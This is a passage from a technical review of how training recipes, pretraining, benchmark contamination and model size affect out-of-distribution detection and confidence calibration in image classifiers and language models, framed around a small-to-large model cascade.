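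For KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest familiar examples in feature space, the two averages are 89.1% and 84.0%, so accuracy matters much less. For GRAM, which compares statistics of the features at many layers, both are 89.7%. This helps explain why, among the weaker models, detection rises steeply with accuracy for MSP but modestly for KNN. It can't explain why detection falls at high accuracy, because $A_{\text{right}}$ itself gets worse there.

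### How newer recipes narrow the logit gap

Many modern training recipes use MixUp and CutMix. MixUp blends two training images, such as a cat at 70% and a dog at 30%, and blends their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and weights the two labels by the area each image covers.

With an ordinary label, a network can always reduce its loss by pushing the right class's logit further above the rest. With a blended label, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the logits, which is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for a label of 70% cat and 30% dog. Label smoothing also makes the best gap finite. If the right class gets 90.01% and each of 999 others gets 0.01%, the best gap is log(9,001) = 9.1.

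These limits reduce overconfidence, but they also discourage the high logits that make familiar images stand out. Krumpl and colleagues plotted the largest logit for ImageNet photographs and for novel photographs of species from iNaturalist. MixUp and CutMix made the distributions narrower, so that they overlapped more. TorchVision 2, which combines both methods with label smoothing and other changes, nearly eliminated the separation:

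| Recipe | Accuracy | ECE | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 3.6% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 20.4% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 18.8% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 41.3% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct caps unusually large features before it computes the energy score. It relies on novel images producing lower but more variable features than familiar ones, as they do under the original recipe. The newer recipes change this pattern, shrink the features, and concentrate them in fewer directions. TorchVision 2 also makes more than a hundred times as many features nearly zero. KNN and GRAM remain comparatively stable because they don't depend on a particular pattern of large features.

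The most accurate of these four models is by far the worst calibrated (see the ECE column), which contradicts a step in the argument by Vaze and colleagues. Calibration doesn't predict detection well either. Across all 56 models, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC is only −0.17, and the adversarially trained models account for most of it.

Updating a cascade's small model from the original weights to TorchVision 2 would raise accuracy by almost five points. But if the gate thresholds the largest logit so as to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of photographs of novel species that never reach the large model would rise from 31% to 78%. Tests on familiar images alone wouldn't reveal this increase.

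Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same problem in newer TorchVision weights, which are more accurate than the older ones but much worse at detecting novel images. They also traced it to the largest logits and identified the augmentations responsible. Correcting for these, during training or afterwards, improved detection and kept accuracy high. Because they changed the suspected cause, this is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation.

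### Matching the detector to the model

Krumpl and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explains. The type of novel image accounts for 34%, the model alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. The particular combination of model and detector accounts for another 21%. This share rises to about a third without the near-OOD sets, which are hard for every detector. SCALE, which rescales a network's features, was the best detector on average, but its results varied widely between recipes. GRAM came second and was much more consistent.

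Results for vision transformers also depend on this combination. In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) tested 222 vision transformers. Some were trained on ImageNet alone and others were pretrained on ImageNet-21k first, with different distortions, regularization and learning rates. They also tested 74 models that started from CLIP. They used NINCO as a source of novel images, along with a range of synthetic images that any good detector should catch.

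Among the transformers trained only on ImageNet, the more accurate models were usually better at detecting NINCO images by their largest logit, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Stronger distortions of the training images improved both accuracy and detection, which some of the newer ResNet-50 recipes did not. The effect of a recipe therefore seems to depend on the architecture, and perhaps on how well the model was trained to begin with.

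The Mahalanobis score with ImageNet-21k pretraining had the lowest error rates on NINCO, with FPR95 falling below 30%. Using the largest logit as the score gave an FPR95 of roughly 45% to 60% for similarly pretrained models. With CLIP pretraining, the Mahalanobis score often missed more than 90% of novel images. Pretraining on more data therefore didn't guarantee features that suited this score.

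Some of the best Mahalanobis detectors on NINCO failed on the synthetic images. Several models with more than 84% accuracy missed between 20% and 80% of them, while some with about 79% accuracy missed almost none. The learning rate used in fine-tuning accounted for much of the difference. At 0.01, most of the ImageNet-21k models had an FPR95 near zero on the synthetic images, but at 0.03 none got below 30%. Müller and Hein suggest that a lower learning rate better preserves the structure the features acquired in pretraining. Fine-tuning still improved detection for every pretrained model.

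Li and colleagues surveyed 54 models, covering nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining, with MSP as the score. Among models with low or moderate ImageNet accuracy, AUROC rises almost linearly with accuracy. From about 75% accuracy upward, models of similar accuracy differ more on ImageNet-OOD, and the pretraining data matters more, partly because it sometimes included the novel classes. The trend for ResNet-50 reverses at a similar accuracy, 76.19%, but the explanation given in that survey is different. Differences in pretraining data can't account for the reversal, because all of the ResNet-50 models were trained on ImageNet alone.

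### Separating accuracy from size

The earlier surveys found a positive correlation partly because they mixed models of different sizes. The following invented example has two sizes and two training recipes:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Small, old recipe | 70% | 80% |
| Small, new recipe | 74% | 78% |
| Large, old recipe | 80% | 88% |
| Large, new recipe | 84% | 86% |

The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.6, close to the 0.65 that Galil and colleagues found. Yet the new recipe makes detection worse at both sizes. Accuracy predicts detection here only because larger models are better at both. Pretraining data can produce the same correlation, since it can also improve both accuracy and detection.

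A survey can refute a general rule with a few counterexamples. A1 and A1h are enough to show that accuracy doesn't determine detection, and A1h and TorchVision 2 show that the more accurate model can be far worse at detection. But a survey can't show what caused a difference between models that differ in several ways. Developers also tend to release the models that did best on accuracy, so public repositories aren't a random sample of possible models. Matched pairs come closer to an experiment, and retraining with a single change, as Xiong and colleagues did, is an experiment.

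Krumpl and colleagues kept the size fixed, so their results don't show whether a larger network trained with the same recipe would detect novelty better. The high correlations within the ResNet and ViT families suggest that it often would, at least with MSP. Krumpl and colleagues did test four ViT-B-sized transformers, which have more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and were trained on ImageNet alone. These were more accurate but no better at detection. This is weak evidence against an effect of size, because the architecture changed too, and many of the 21 detectors were developed on convolutional networks.

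## Audits of what benchmarks count as novel

An input is novel to the task if it belongs to none of the task's classes, and novel to the model if nothing like it appeared anywhere in the model's training. For a network trained from scratch on the task, the two are nearly the same. With a pretrained network, an input can be novel to the task but not to the model, such as an airplane given to the cat-and-dog classifier when its pretraining data included similar airplanes.

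A cascade mostly needs to detect inputs that are new to its task. The online shop benefits if its small model defers the message about a smoking charger, whether or not pretraining included similar messages, so earlier exposure is a fair advantage. That exposure becomes a problem when researchers use results on such familiar inputs to predict how a model will handle inputs that were also missing from its pretraining. Many popular test sets draw on ImageNet-21k or the web, so large pretrained models may look better at detection partly because the test inputs were not new to them.

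### Test images that resemble the pretraining data

In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) chose novel images that resembled the pretraining data. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a final linear layer on a familiar dataset such as CIFAR-100. The novel images came from 30 ImageNet classes that the familiar dataset lacks. The pretraining data did not include these exact images, but it included roughly 1,200 others from each class.

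Some of the networks had learned from ImageNet's labels. Others had used self-supervised methods (BYOL, MoCo v2 and iBOT), which need no labels. These are the results with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and MSP as the score:

| Network and pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 76.5% | 72.9% | 72.5% |
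| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 69.2% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S, labels | 75.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 78.5% | 74.4% | 55.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the type of pretraining makes little difference. On the ImageNet classes, the self-supervised networks do worse, and two of them are near chance, even though iBOT gives the most accurate classifier in the table. CLIP with a linear layer on its frozen features has the same weakness. Its ViT-B reached an AUROC of 68.0% on the ImageNet classes, compared with 93.4% for a ViT-B pretrained with labels.

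Miyai and colleagues attribute the gap to how pretraining arranges images in feature space. Pretraining with labels pulls all images of a class toward one point, so a novel class forms a compact cluster that tends to lie outside the regions of the familiar classes. Pretraining without labels leaves the images of a class more scattered, and some fall where the linear layer confidently predicts a familiar class.

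This is plausible, but scatter alone wouldn't push the AUROC well below chance. With the energy score, MoCo v2's AUROC fell to 34.9%, so the novel photographs usually scored as more familiar than the familiar ones. CIFAR images are tiny pictures enlarged to fit the network, and sharp photographs like those in its pretraining data may produce larger logits.

The frozen features still contained the missing information. Scoring inputs by their distance to the nearest familiar examples raised MoCo v2's AUROC from 49.2% to 100.0%, though blur may explain part of that result. When the familiar data was Caltech-101, a set of larger object photographs, the same change raised MoCo v2's AUROC from 85.4% to 96.4% on 20 ImageNet classes.

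Every ImageNet-pretrained network in the comparison had trained on the classes treated as novel, so the experiment compares kinds of exposure to them. Measuring the effect of exposure itself would require pretraining the same network with and without those classes.

### Familiar objects in the novel test sets

Some test images aren't even novel to the task. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of eleven datasets that researchers use as novel inputs for ImageNet classifiers. They looked for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and set unclear cases aside:

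| Supposedly novel dataset | Images with a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' benchmark | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole class overlapped with an ImageNet class. Places contains hayfields, for example, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases, an image happened to include an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plate beside a table knife.

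These errors penalize better models. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognized the oranges in the background, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 mislabelled the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the benchmark credited it with detecting a novel input.

The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share $c$ of the test set contains familiar objects, and a detector accepts 95% of familiar images and a share $f$ of truly novel ones. Its measured error is

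$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{measured}} = 0.95\,c + (1-c)\,f$$

On Places, a flawless detector with $f = 0$ would have an error of $0.95 \times 0.595 = 56.5\%$, assuming it is equally likely to accept familiar objects in the background and the foreground. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, report an error of 25.3% on Places for EVA02-L, a pretrained vision transformer with 305 million parameters, using the best of 21 detectors. The flawless detector would therefore rank far below EVA02-L on this benchmark, even though EVA02-L still had an error of 9.2% on the cleaned sample of Places. Cleaning reduced EVA02-L's average error over all eleven datasets from 22.6% to 12.2%.

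The surveys that linked accuracy to detection used some of these datasets. Contamination lowers the detection scores of models that recognize more objects, so it is unlikely to have created the positive correlation and may have weakened it. It also can't explain why detection collapsed under the newer ResNet-50 training recipes, because the same collapse occurred on iNaturalist photographs, very few of which contain familiar objects.

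### NINCO and the new rankings

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They researched each of its 64 classes and checked all 5,879 images themselves. ViM, which combines features with logits, had been the best detector for the ImageNet-21k vision transformer on the older datasets. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score ranked first for this model, and a relative version of it, which subtracts the distance to the data as a whole, rose from sixth to second.

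The ranking of models also changed. Vision transformers pretrained with CLIP had been the best detectors on the older datasets when using MSP. On NINCO, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k narrowly beat the best of them, with an average FPR95 of 47.2% against 48.8%. The gap widened when each model used its best detection method. The vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached 27.5%, while the best CLIP-pretrained one reached 39.1%, even with further training on part of ImageNet-21k. An EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images was more accurate than its counterpart trained without them but slightly worse at detection.

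NINCO's images are free of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but most of its classes do appear in ImageNet-21k. The averages that Bitterwolf and colleagues report imply that 55 classes overlap with it and nine don't. If pretraining helped only through exposure to the test classes, its advantage should disappear on those nine. The table gives FPR95 with the best detector for each network, and the last two columns show how many points pretraining on ImageNet-21k removed:

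| Network | ImageNet only | With ImageNet-21k | Gain, 55 overlapping classes | Gain, nine other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 57.1% | 27.5% | 30.4 | 24.5 |
| Swin V2-B | 60.0% | 37.4% | 25.3 | 22.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 58.6% | 40.5% | 21.7 | 28.7 |
| BiT ResNet | 64.1% | 40.7% | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 54.4% | 45.4% | 7.3 | 17.6 |
| DeiT3-B | 56.9% | 47.7% | 10.3 | 6.2 |

The gain averages 19.7 points on the overlapping classes and 20.8 on the others. This is the best evidence in these audits that pretraining does more than expose a network to the test classes. The evidence is limited because nine classes is a small sample, those classes differ in difficulty from the rest, and choosing the best detector after the fact inflates every network's score. A class missing from ImageNet-21k's labels can also resemble one that is included.

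### How exposure can help or hurt

Seeing a new class during pretraining helps detection when it teaches the network to separate that class from a similar familiar one. The Galápagos fur seal belongs to no ImageNet class, but ImageNet-21k has a "fur seal" class. A vision transformer trained to predict the ImageNet-21k classes labelled 92% of NINCO's fur seals correctly. The best detector on NINCO, a vision transformer pretrained on the same data and fine-tuned on ImageNet, still accepted 98% of them as familiar, often classifying them as sea lions. The detector therefore made almost no use of a distinction that its pretraining data was enough to teach.

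Rozumnyi and colleagues found a similar gap in CLIP-like models. They tested eight models on 655 photographs that had been mislabeled in ImageNet's validation set. Annotators identified the true subjects, which belong to 522 classes outside ImageNet. When the models scored these images using only ImageNet's class names, FPR95 averaged 77.8%, even with the best scoring function for each model. Adding the 522 correct names as alternatives reduced it to 13.8%. Someone running a detector would not have that list, and the best practical substitute, names of similar classes generated by a language model, gave an FPR95 of 58.6%.

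Exposure during pretraining can also make an input look ordinary if the score measures fit to the pretraining data. Suppose a customer pastes the lyrics of a famous song into the shop's message box. A language model that has memorized the song assigns the lyrics high probability, so a score based on that probability might rate them as more familiar than a clumsily written billing question. A Mahalanobis score fitted to the shop's own messages would probably place the lyrics far from those messages, and the model's exposure to the song can help it do so.

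### New classes and changes of style

A detector can also do well on a benchmark by detecting a change of style. To prevent this, *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) draws its novel images from ImageNet-21k, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet. It excludes ImageNet's own classes along with broader and narrower terms, since "frozen dessert" includes ice cream, an ImageNet class. It also excludes all living things, whose categories overlap in confusing ways, and objects that people can hardly tell apart, such as violas and violins. After a manual check, 31,807 images from 637 classes remained.

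They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. One detector, ASH-B, prunes a network's features. On OpenImage-O, whose images come from another source, it had an AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 84.6% for MSP. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B scored 79.5% and MSP 79.8%, and no detector beat MSP by a full point. Much of the apparent progress over MSP seems to have come from detecting differences in style or source.

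ImageNet-R shows familiar ImageNet classes in new styles, such as drawings and sculptures. ViM gave a random photograph from a new class a higher novelty score than a random ImageNet-R image only 36% of the time, so it usually rated the familiar class as more novel. Even untrained ResNet-50s detected blurred photographs better than chance, but they performed at chance on ImageNet-OOD.

A cascade might reasonably defer a drawing to a larger model if the small model would misclassify it. When Yang and colleagues counted every misclassified input as one to flag, maximum softmax probability (MSP) beat all eight alternatives. These networks weren't pretrained on a larger dataset, so the result doesn't contradict the large gains from feature-based scores on NINCO.

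ImageNet-OOD controls for style, but it overlaps with common pretraining data. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out in *ICONIC-444* that many modern networks are pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so they may already have trained on similar images, which could inflate their scores.

### Language models with undisclosed training data

Novelty to the task is still well defined when a language model's training data are secret. A shop, for example, can fit a detector to its own billing, delivery and returns messages without knowing what the model was trained on. Novelty to the model is much harder to establish, because an outsider can't show that trillions of undisclosed tokens contain nothing like a given text.

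CLINC150 is a public benchmark that marks which requests are out of scope, so a model whose training data included it could have learned some of the answers. This matters most for a prompted model such as Claude Haiku, which has to judge whether each request is in scope.

Using test inputs created after training rules out exact copies, but it doesn't guarantee that the inputs are of a new kind. A message about a charger released last week may be an ordinary return request. A message about a smoking charger may fit none of the shop's categories, even if it resembles many older messages. Fort and colleagues' DNA experiment came closer to testing new kinds of input because it used classes of bacteria discovered after the period covered by the pretraining data. An equivalent test for language models would need both new and familiar kinds of request, all written after the training cutoff. Without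 recent familiar requests for comparison, a detector could succeed by picking up new product names or changes in writing style.

The two models in a cascade may also have different training data. An input can then be novel to the small model but not to the large one. A benchmark that defines novelty by the input alone hides this difference.

### Which gains survive

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet with seven networks that had further pretraining. The figures are FPR95 with the best of 21 detectors for each network and test set:

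| Test set | ResNet-50 | Seven pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned samples of the eleven older sets | 51.6% | 12.0% to 23.3% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% to 32.0% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% to 40.7% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet photographs | 80.2% | 64.4% to 73.3% |

The pretrained networks still do better after familiar objects are removed, but their advantage is smaller on the mislabelled photographs. These photographs, which had already misled ImageNet's human labellers, are unusually hard. The pretrained networks are also larger and newer, so this comparison, unlike the matched pairs on NINCO, doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

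The results on ImageNet-OOD suggest that exposure to labels accounts for part of the gain. The five networks that had trained on ImageNet-21k labels scored between 18.8% and 36.5% (lower is better). The two that hadn't, DINOv2 and DINOv3, did worst, at 40.7% and 38.4%, although they were the largest. They were also the only ones with frozen features, which could explain the difference instead. Both still did far better than the ResNet-50.

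The evidence that size alone improves detection is weaker. The DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters, about 22 times as many as EVA02-L, but the two scored nearly the same on the mislabelled photographs, at 64.4% and 65.0%. The steady gains with size among smaller DINOv3 models came partly from results on SSB-hard. The benchmark's contamination rate may be lower than 41.6% for the 200 familiar classes in that experiment, but none of these audits repeated the comparison on a cleaned version.

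Gains on everyday photographs may not carry over to specialized images. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP-based detectors struggled to varying degrees on three harder benchmarks. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes the overlap between benchmarks and CLIP's pretraining data as information leakage and recommends testing on pathology slides or satellite images instead.

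ICONIC-444 contains 3.1 million new photographs of small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine. The familiar classes are foods such as almonds and wheat, and the novel ones include other foods, glass and cigarette butts. Krumpl and colleagues found that larger networks, including pretrained vision transformers and CLIP, had no clear advantage over small networks trained from scratch, especially on novel objects from the same machine. Some tasks had hundreds of thousands of labelled training images, which leaves pretraining less to add. Even so, the advantage that large pretrained networks show on NINCO may not carry over to industrial sorting.

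## Calibration across model sizes and training stages

If a small model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a cascade that accepts its answers at or above 90% confidence lets through far more errors than the operator planned for. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether larger models are better calibrated, partly because some measured calibration on inputs similar to the training data and others on inputs that differ from it.

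The older view, that larger networks are less well calibrated, comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues' *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which compared the five-layer LeNet with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Increasing a ResNet's depth at a fixed width, or its width at a fixed depth, substantially raised its expected calibration error (ECE).

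Guo and colleagues' explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the correct class from 90% to 99% cuts the loss, $-\log p$, from 0.105 to 0.010. A larger network can do this for more of its training images, and the extra confidence carries over to test images that it gets wrong. In one training run, the ResNet's test error fell from 29% to 27% even as its probabilities got worse, as measured by test loss. Weakening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worsened calibration, though they did not claim to have proved that these factors caused the miscalibration.

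### Newer image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families. Vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and BiT (a family of pretrained ResNets) were both accurate and well calibrated, so the trend towards worse calibration reported in 2017 had not continued in these newer models. Within most families, though, larger models had a slightly higher expected calibration error (ECE) on in-distribution images.

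This pattern is clearest after temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one number chosen on held-out data and so removes most of its average over- or underconfidence. The table gives the remaining ECE on ImageNet for two BiT networks:

| Pretraining images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101, three times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
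| 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

The larger network is worse calibrated in every row, and the amount of pretraining data has no consistent effect. This is compatible with Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika's finding that pretraining greatly improves calibration, because they compared pretraining with no pretraining, while all the BiT networks were pretrained. Minderer and colleagues also varied the length of pretraining separately from the amount of data. Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate and somewhat worse calibrated.

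The effect of size reversed on shifted images, where the larger models were better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues tested the models on blurred and pixelated photographs, on drawings and sculptures of ImageNet classes, and on photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) found the same on a larger scale in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection...*. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained models, with 3 million to 600 million parameters, on collections that contain the same classes in several styles or from several sources, and held one style or source back for testing. For example, they fine-tuned models on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then tested them on art. ECE on the held-out data fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and more pretraining data also lowered it.

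VGG networks (an older convolutional design) and MLP-Mixers were exceptions. The MLP-Mixer result is surprising because Minderer and colleagues had found that family to be among the best calibrated. The difference may come from pretraining, since Naganuma and colleagues mostly studied models pretrained on ImageNet and its extensions.

Naganuma and colleagues conclude that larger models are less overconfident under shift. The ECE doesn't show whether their confidence is actually lower. When a model is overconfident in every bin, the definition of the ECE simplifies to

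$$\text{ECE} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

An overconfident model that gains 20 points of accuracy and 5 points of confidence lowers its ECE by 15 points, even though it has become more confident. Larger models were also more accurate on the unseen styles, so at least part of their improvement in ECE may have come from higher accuracy.

In both studies, the shifted images still belonged to known classes. When an input belongs to an unknown class, every answer is wrong, so accuracy on such inputs is zero and the ECE equals the average confidence. The MSP of a classifier with $K$ classes is at least $1/K$, so the online shop's three-class model has an ECE of at least 33% on messages that fit none of its classes, however large the model is. Better calibration on drawings of known objects is therefore weak evidence that a larger model would have low confidence on a message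 about a smoking charger.

### Steady confidence, rising accuracy

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang et al., 2021) found that language models that generate answers to questions are also poorly calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) then found that calibration improves with model size, and several later studies found the same, at least for short answers.

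*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) helps explain why. Shen asked eleven instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests), with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions lead to wrong answers. Accuracy rose with size in every model family, but the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. ECE fell with size because accuracy got closer to the stated confidence, which hardly changed.

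Two Gemma 3 models on ARC-Challenge illustrate this:

| | 1 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.5% | 89.2% |
| ECE | 68.7% | 6.8% |
| AUROC for detecting its own errors | 0.516 | 0.509 |

If both models are overconfident in every bin, their average confidences are about 94% and 96%. The AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is close to chance for both models. Out of 1,000 questions, the small model gets about 745 wrong and the large one about 108, but neither model's confidence helps to find those errors. The tenfold improvement in ECE therefore doesn't help a cascade decide which answers to defer.

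As the Qwen2.5 models grow from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, their AUROC rises from 0.522 to 0.655 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. The Llama models' AUROC on ARC-Challenge barely changes, from 0.531 at 1 billion parameters to 0.538 at 8 billion. Size can therefore improve the ranking of answers, but less reliably than it improves ECE.

Shen shuffled the answer options in TruthfulQA before running the models, because the right option always came first in the version Shen used. Without the shuffling, a model that confidently preferred the first letter would have looked accurate and well calibrated.

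Temperature scaling can't repair the smallest models. For a stated confidence $c$, it computes

$$\hat c = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

If $c$ is above 50%, the logarithm is positive, and dividing it by any positive $T$ leaves $\hat c$ above 50%. If a model's confidence is always above 50% but its accuracy is only 22.4%, its ECE therefore stays above 27.6%. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters has this accuracy on TruthfulQA, and its ECE after the best temperature scaling was 28.3%. Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm by a fitted slope and adds a constant, reduced the ECE to 6.0%. But with a positive slope it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC remained 0.477.

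### When accuracy is held fixed

Comparing models only on questions where they give the same answers removes the effect of accuracy. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) did this for three sizes of language model on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. On 1,436 questions, the three models were either all right or all wrong, so each had an accuracy of 54.3%. Their calibration was compared using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The score rose with each increase in model size, and higher is worse.

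A calculation shows how this can happen. At 54.3% accuracy, a model that gives every answer 80% confidence has a Brier score of 0.543 × 0.2² + 0.457 × 0.8² = 0.314. At 90% confidence, the score worsens to 0.376 because the extra confidence improves it slightly on right answers and harms it much more on wrong ones. The selection of questions makes this a harsh test, because questions that all three models get wrong are likely to be very hard or misleading. Larger models may be better calibrated on the questions that the comparison leaves out.

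The best evidence for the opposite result comes from Pythia, a family of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters that were all trained on the same text in the same order. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested them on MMLU, an easier benchmark related to MMLU-Pro. Every model scored only slightly better than guessing, but ECE fell steadily as size increased. This improvement came from the larger models assigning lower, more appropriate probabilities to their answers, rather than from higher accuracy.

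The two kinds of result may be compatible. Zhu and colleagues read the probabilities that models assigned to answer letters straight after pretraining, while Shen asked instruction-tuned models to write down a number. The choice of signal can greatly change the measured calibration even within one model. In *LITCAB*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) tested Llama2-7B on questions that people had typed into Google. Its ECE was 17.1% with token probabilities, 51.6% with stated confidence, and 14.5% with the level of agreement among several sampled answers.

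Other recent studies also disagree about how model size affects confidence. *BAS* (2026) found that larger models generally had more reliable confidence as well as higher accuracy, though with many exceptions. One of its measures takes the error rate among answers above a confidence cut-off and averages it over different cut-offs. Higher accuracy alone can improve this measure, so it doesn't show whether larger models were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) measured this ranking under domain shift, where the questions come from an unfamiliar field. Accuracy rose with size, but the ranking stayed about as good. The most accurate model did not have the best ranking on any of the three datasets.

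### Long answers, other languages and medical images

For long answers, larger models are not clearly better calibrated, even when measured by ECE. Liu, Khalifa and Wang tested models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on tasks that required phrases, sentences or paragraphs. Within the LLaMA family, the 30-billion-parameter model was the best calibrated on phrases, but not on sentences or paragraphs. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower ECE than any of the larger models on the tasks it could attempt. It was less accurate than they were, but it was rarely overconfident about wrong answers.

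To measure calibration in a paragraph, they split it into separate claims, checked each claim against Wikipedia with GPT-4, and computed a confidence from the $L$ tokens that expressed the claim:

$$\text{confidence} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\right)^{1/L}$$

The geometric mean of a claim's token probabilities can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. If a model assigns 99% to nine tokens of a ten-token claim but only 30% to the year of an event, its confidence in the whole claim is 88%. A larger model that predicts the words around the year more accurately would raise this figure even if it still assigned 30% to the year. Some of the poor calibration on long answers could therefore come from how confidence is measured.

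Multilingual models supply another counterexample, though the study that contains it draws the opposite conclusion. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, fine-tuned models on English questions and tested them in many languages. Their text says that calibration improves with size. Their own figures for XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, show it getting worse on all three tests:

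| Test | Exact answers, Base | Exact answers, Large | ECE, Base | ECE, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | 54.9% | 56.0% | 12.4% | 21.6% |
| TyDiQA | 50.0% | 56.9% | 14.8% | 20.3% |
| MLQA | 39.0% | 43.9% | 25.0% | 26.9% |

On XQuAD, the larger model was about one point more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was more than nine points higher, so its confidence must have risen far more than its accuracy. Calibration did improve with size on MLQA for mT5, a family that generates its answers. ECE fell from 33.8% for the small model to 29.7% for the base model and 27.4% for the large one.

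*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found no consistent effect of model size on calibration in models that answer questions about medical images. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse calibrated in seven, although larger models tended to be more accurate. Calibration improved in four of the six comparisons between models with 2 billion parameters and those with 7 or 8 billion, but the average change was tiny. It got worse in five of the nine comparisons between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and those with 30 billion or more.

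### Language models on unfamiliar questions

Yang and colleagues also show that confidence falls less than accuracy when inputs shift. Averaged over five models, 67.5% of the answers to XQuAD's English questions were exactly right, with an ECE of 7.3%. When the same questions were asked in eleven other languages, in which the models had not been fine-tuned, 44.1% of the answers were exactly right and the ECE was 18.0%. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence fell from about 75% to 62%, only about half as much as accuracy did.

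Question difficulty has a similar effect, even when the language stays the same. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that commercial language models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more finely graded confidence. So a model can look well calibrated on a mixture of easy and hard questions but still be badly overconfident on the hard ones, which are the most important for a cascade to defer.

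A temperature correction fitted on one set of questions may not suit another. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Shen found that the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, so the model's confidence needed almost no adjustment there, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA. An operator who checked calibration only on ARC-Challenge's science questions would have missed the large correction needed on TruthfulQA.

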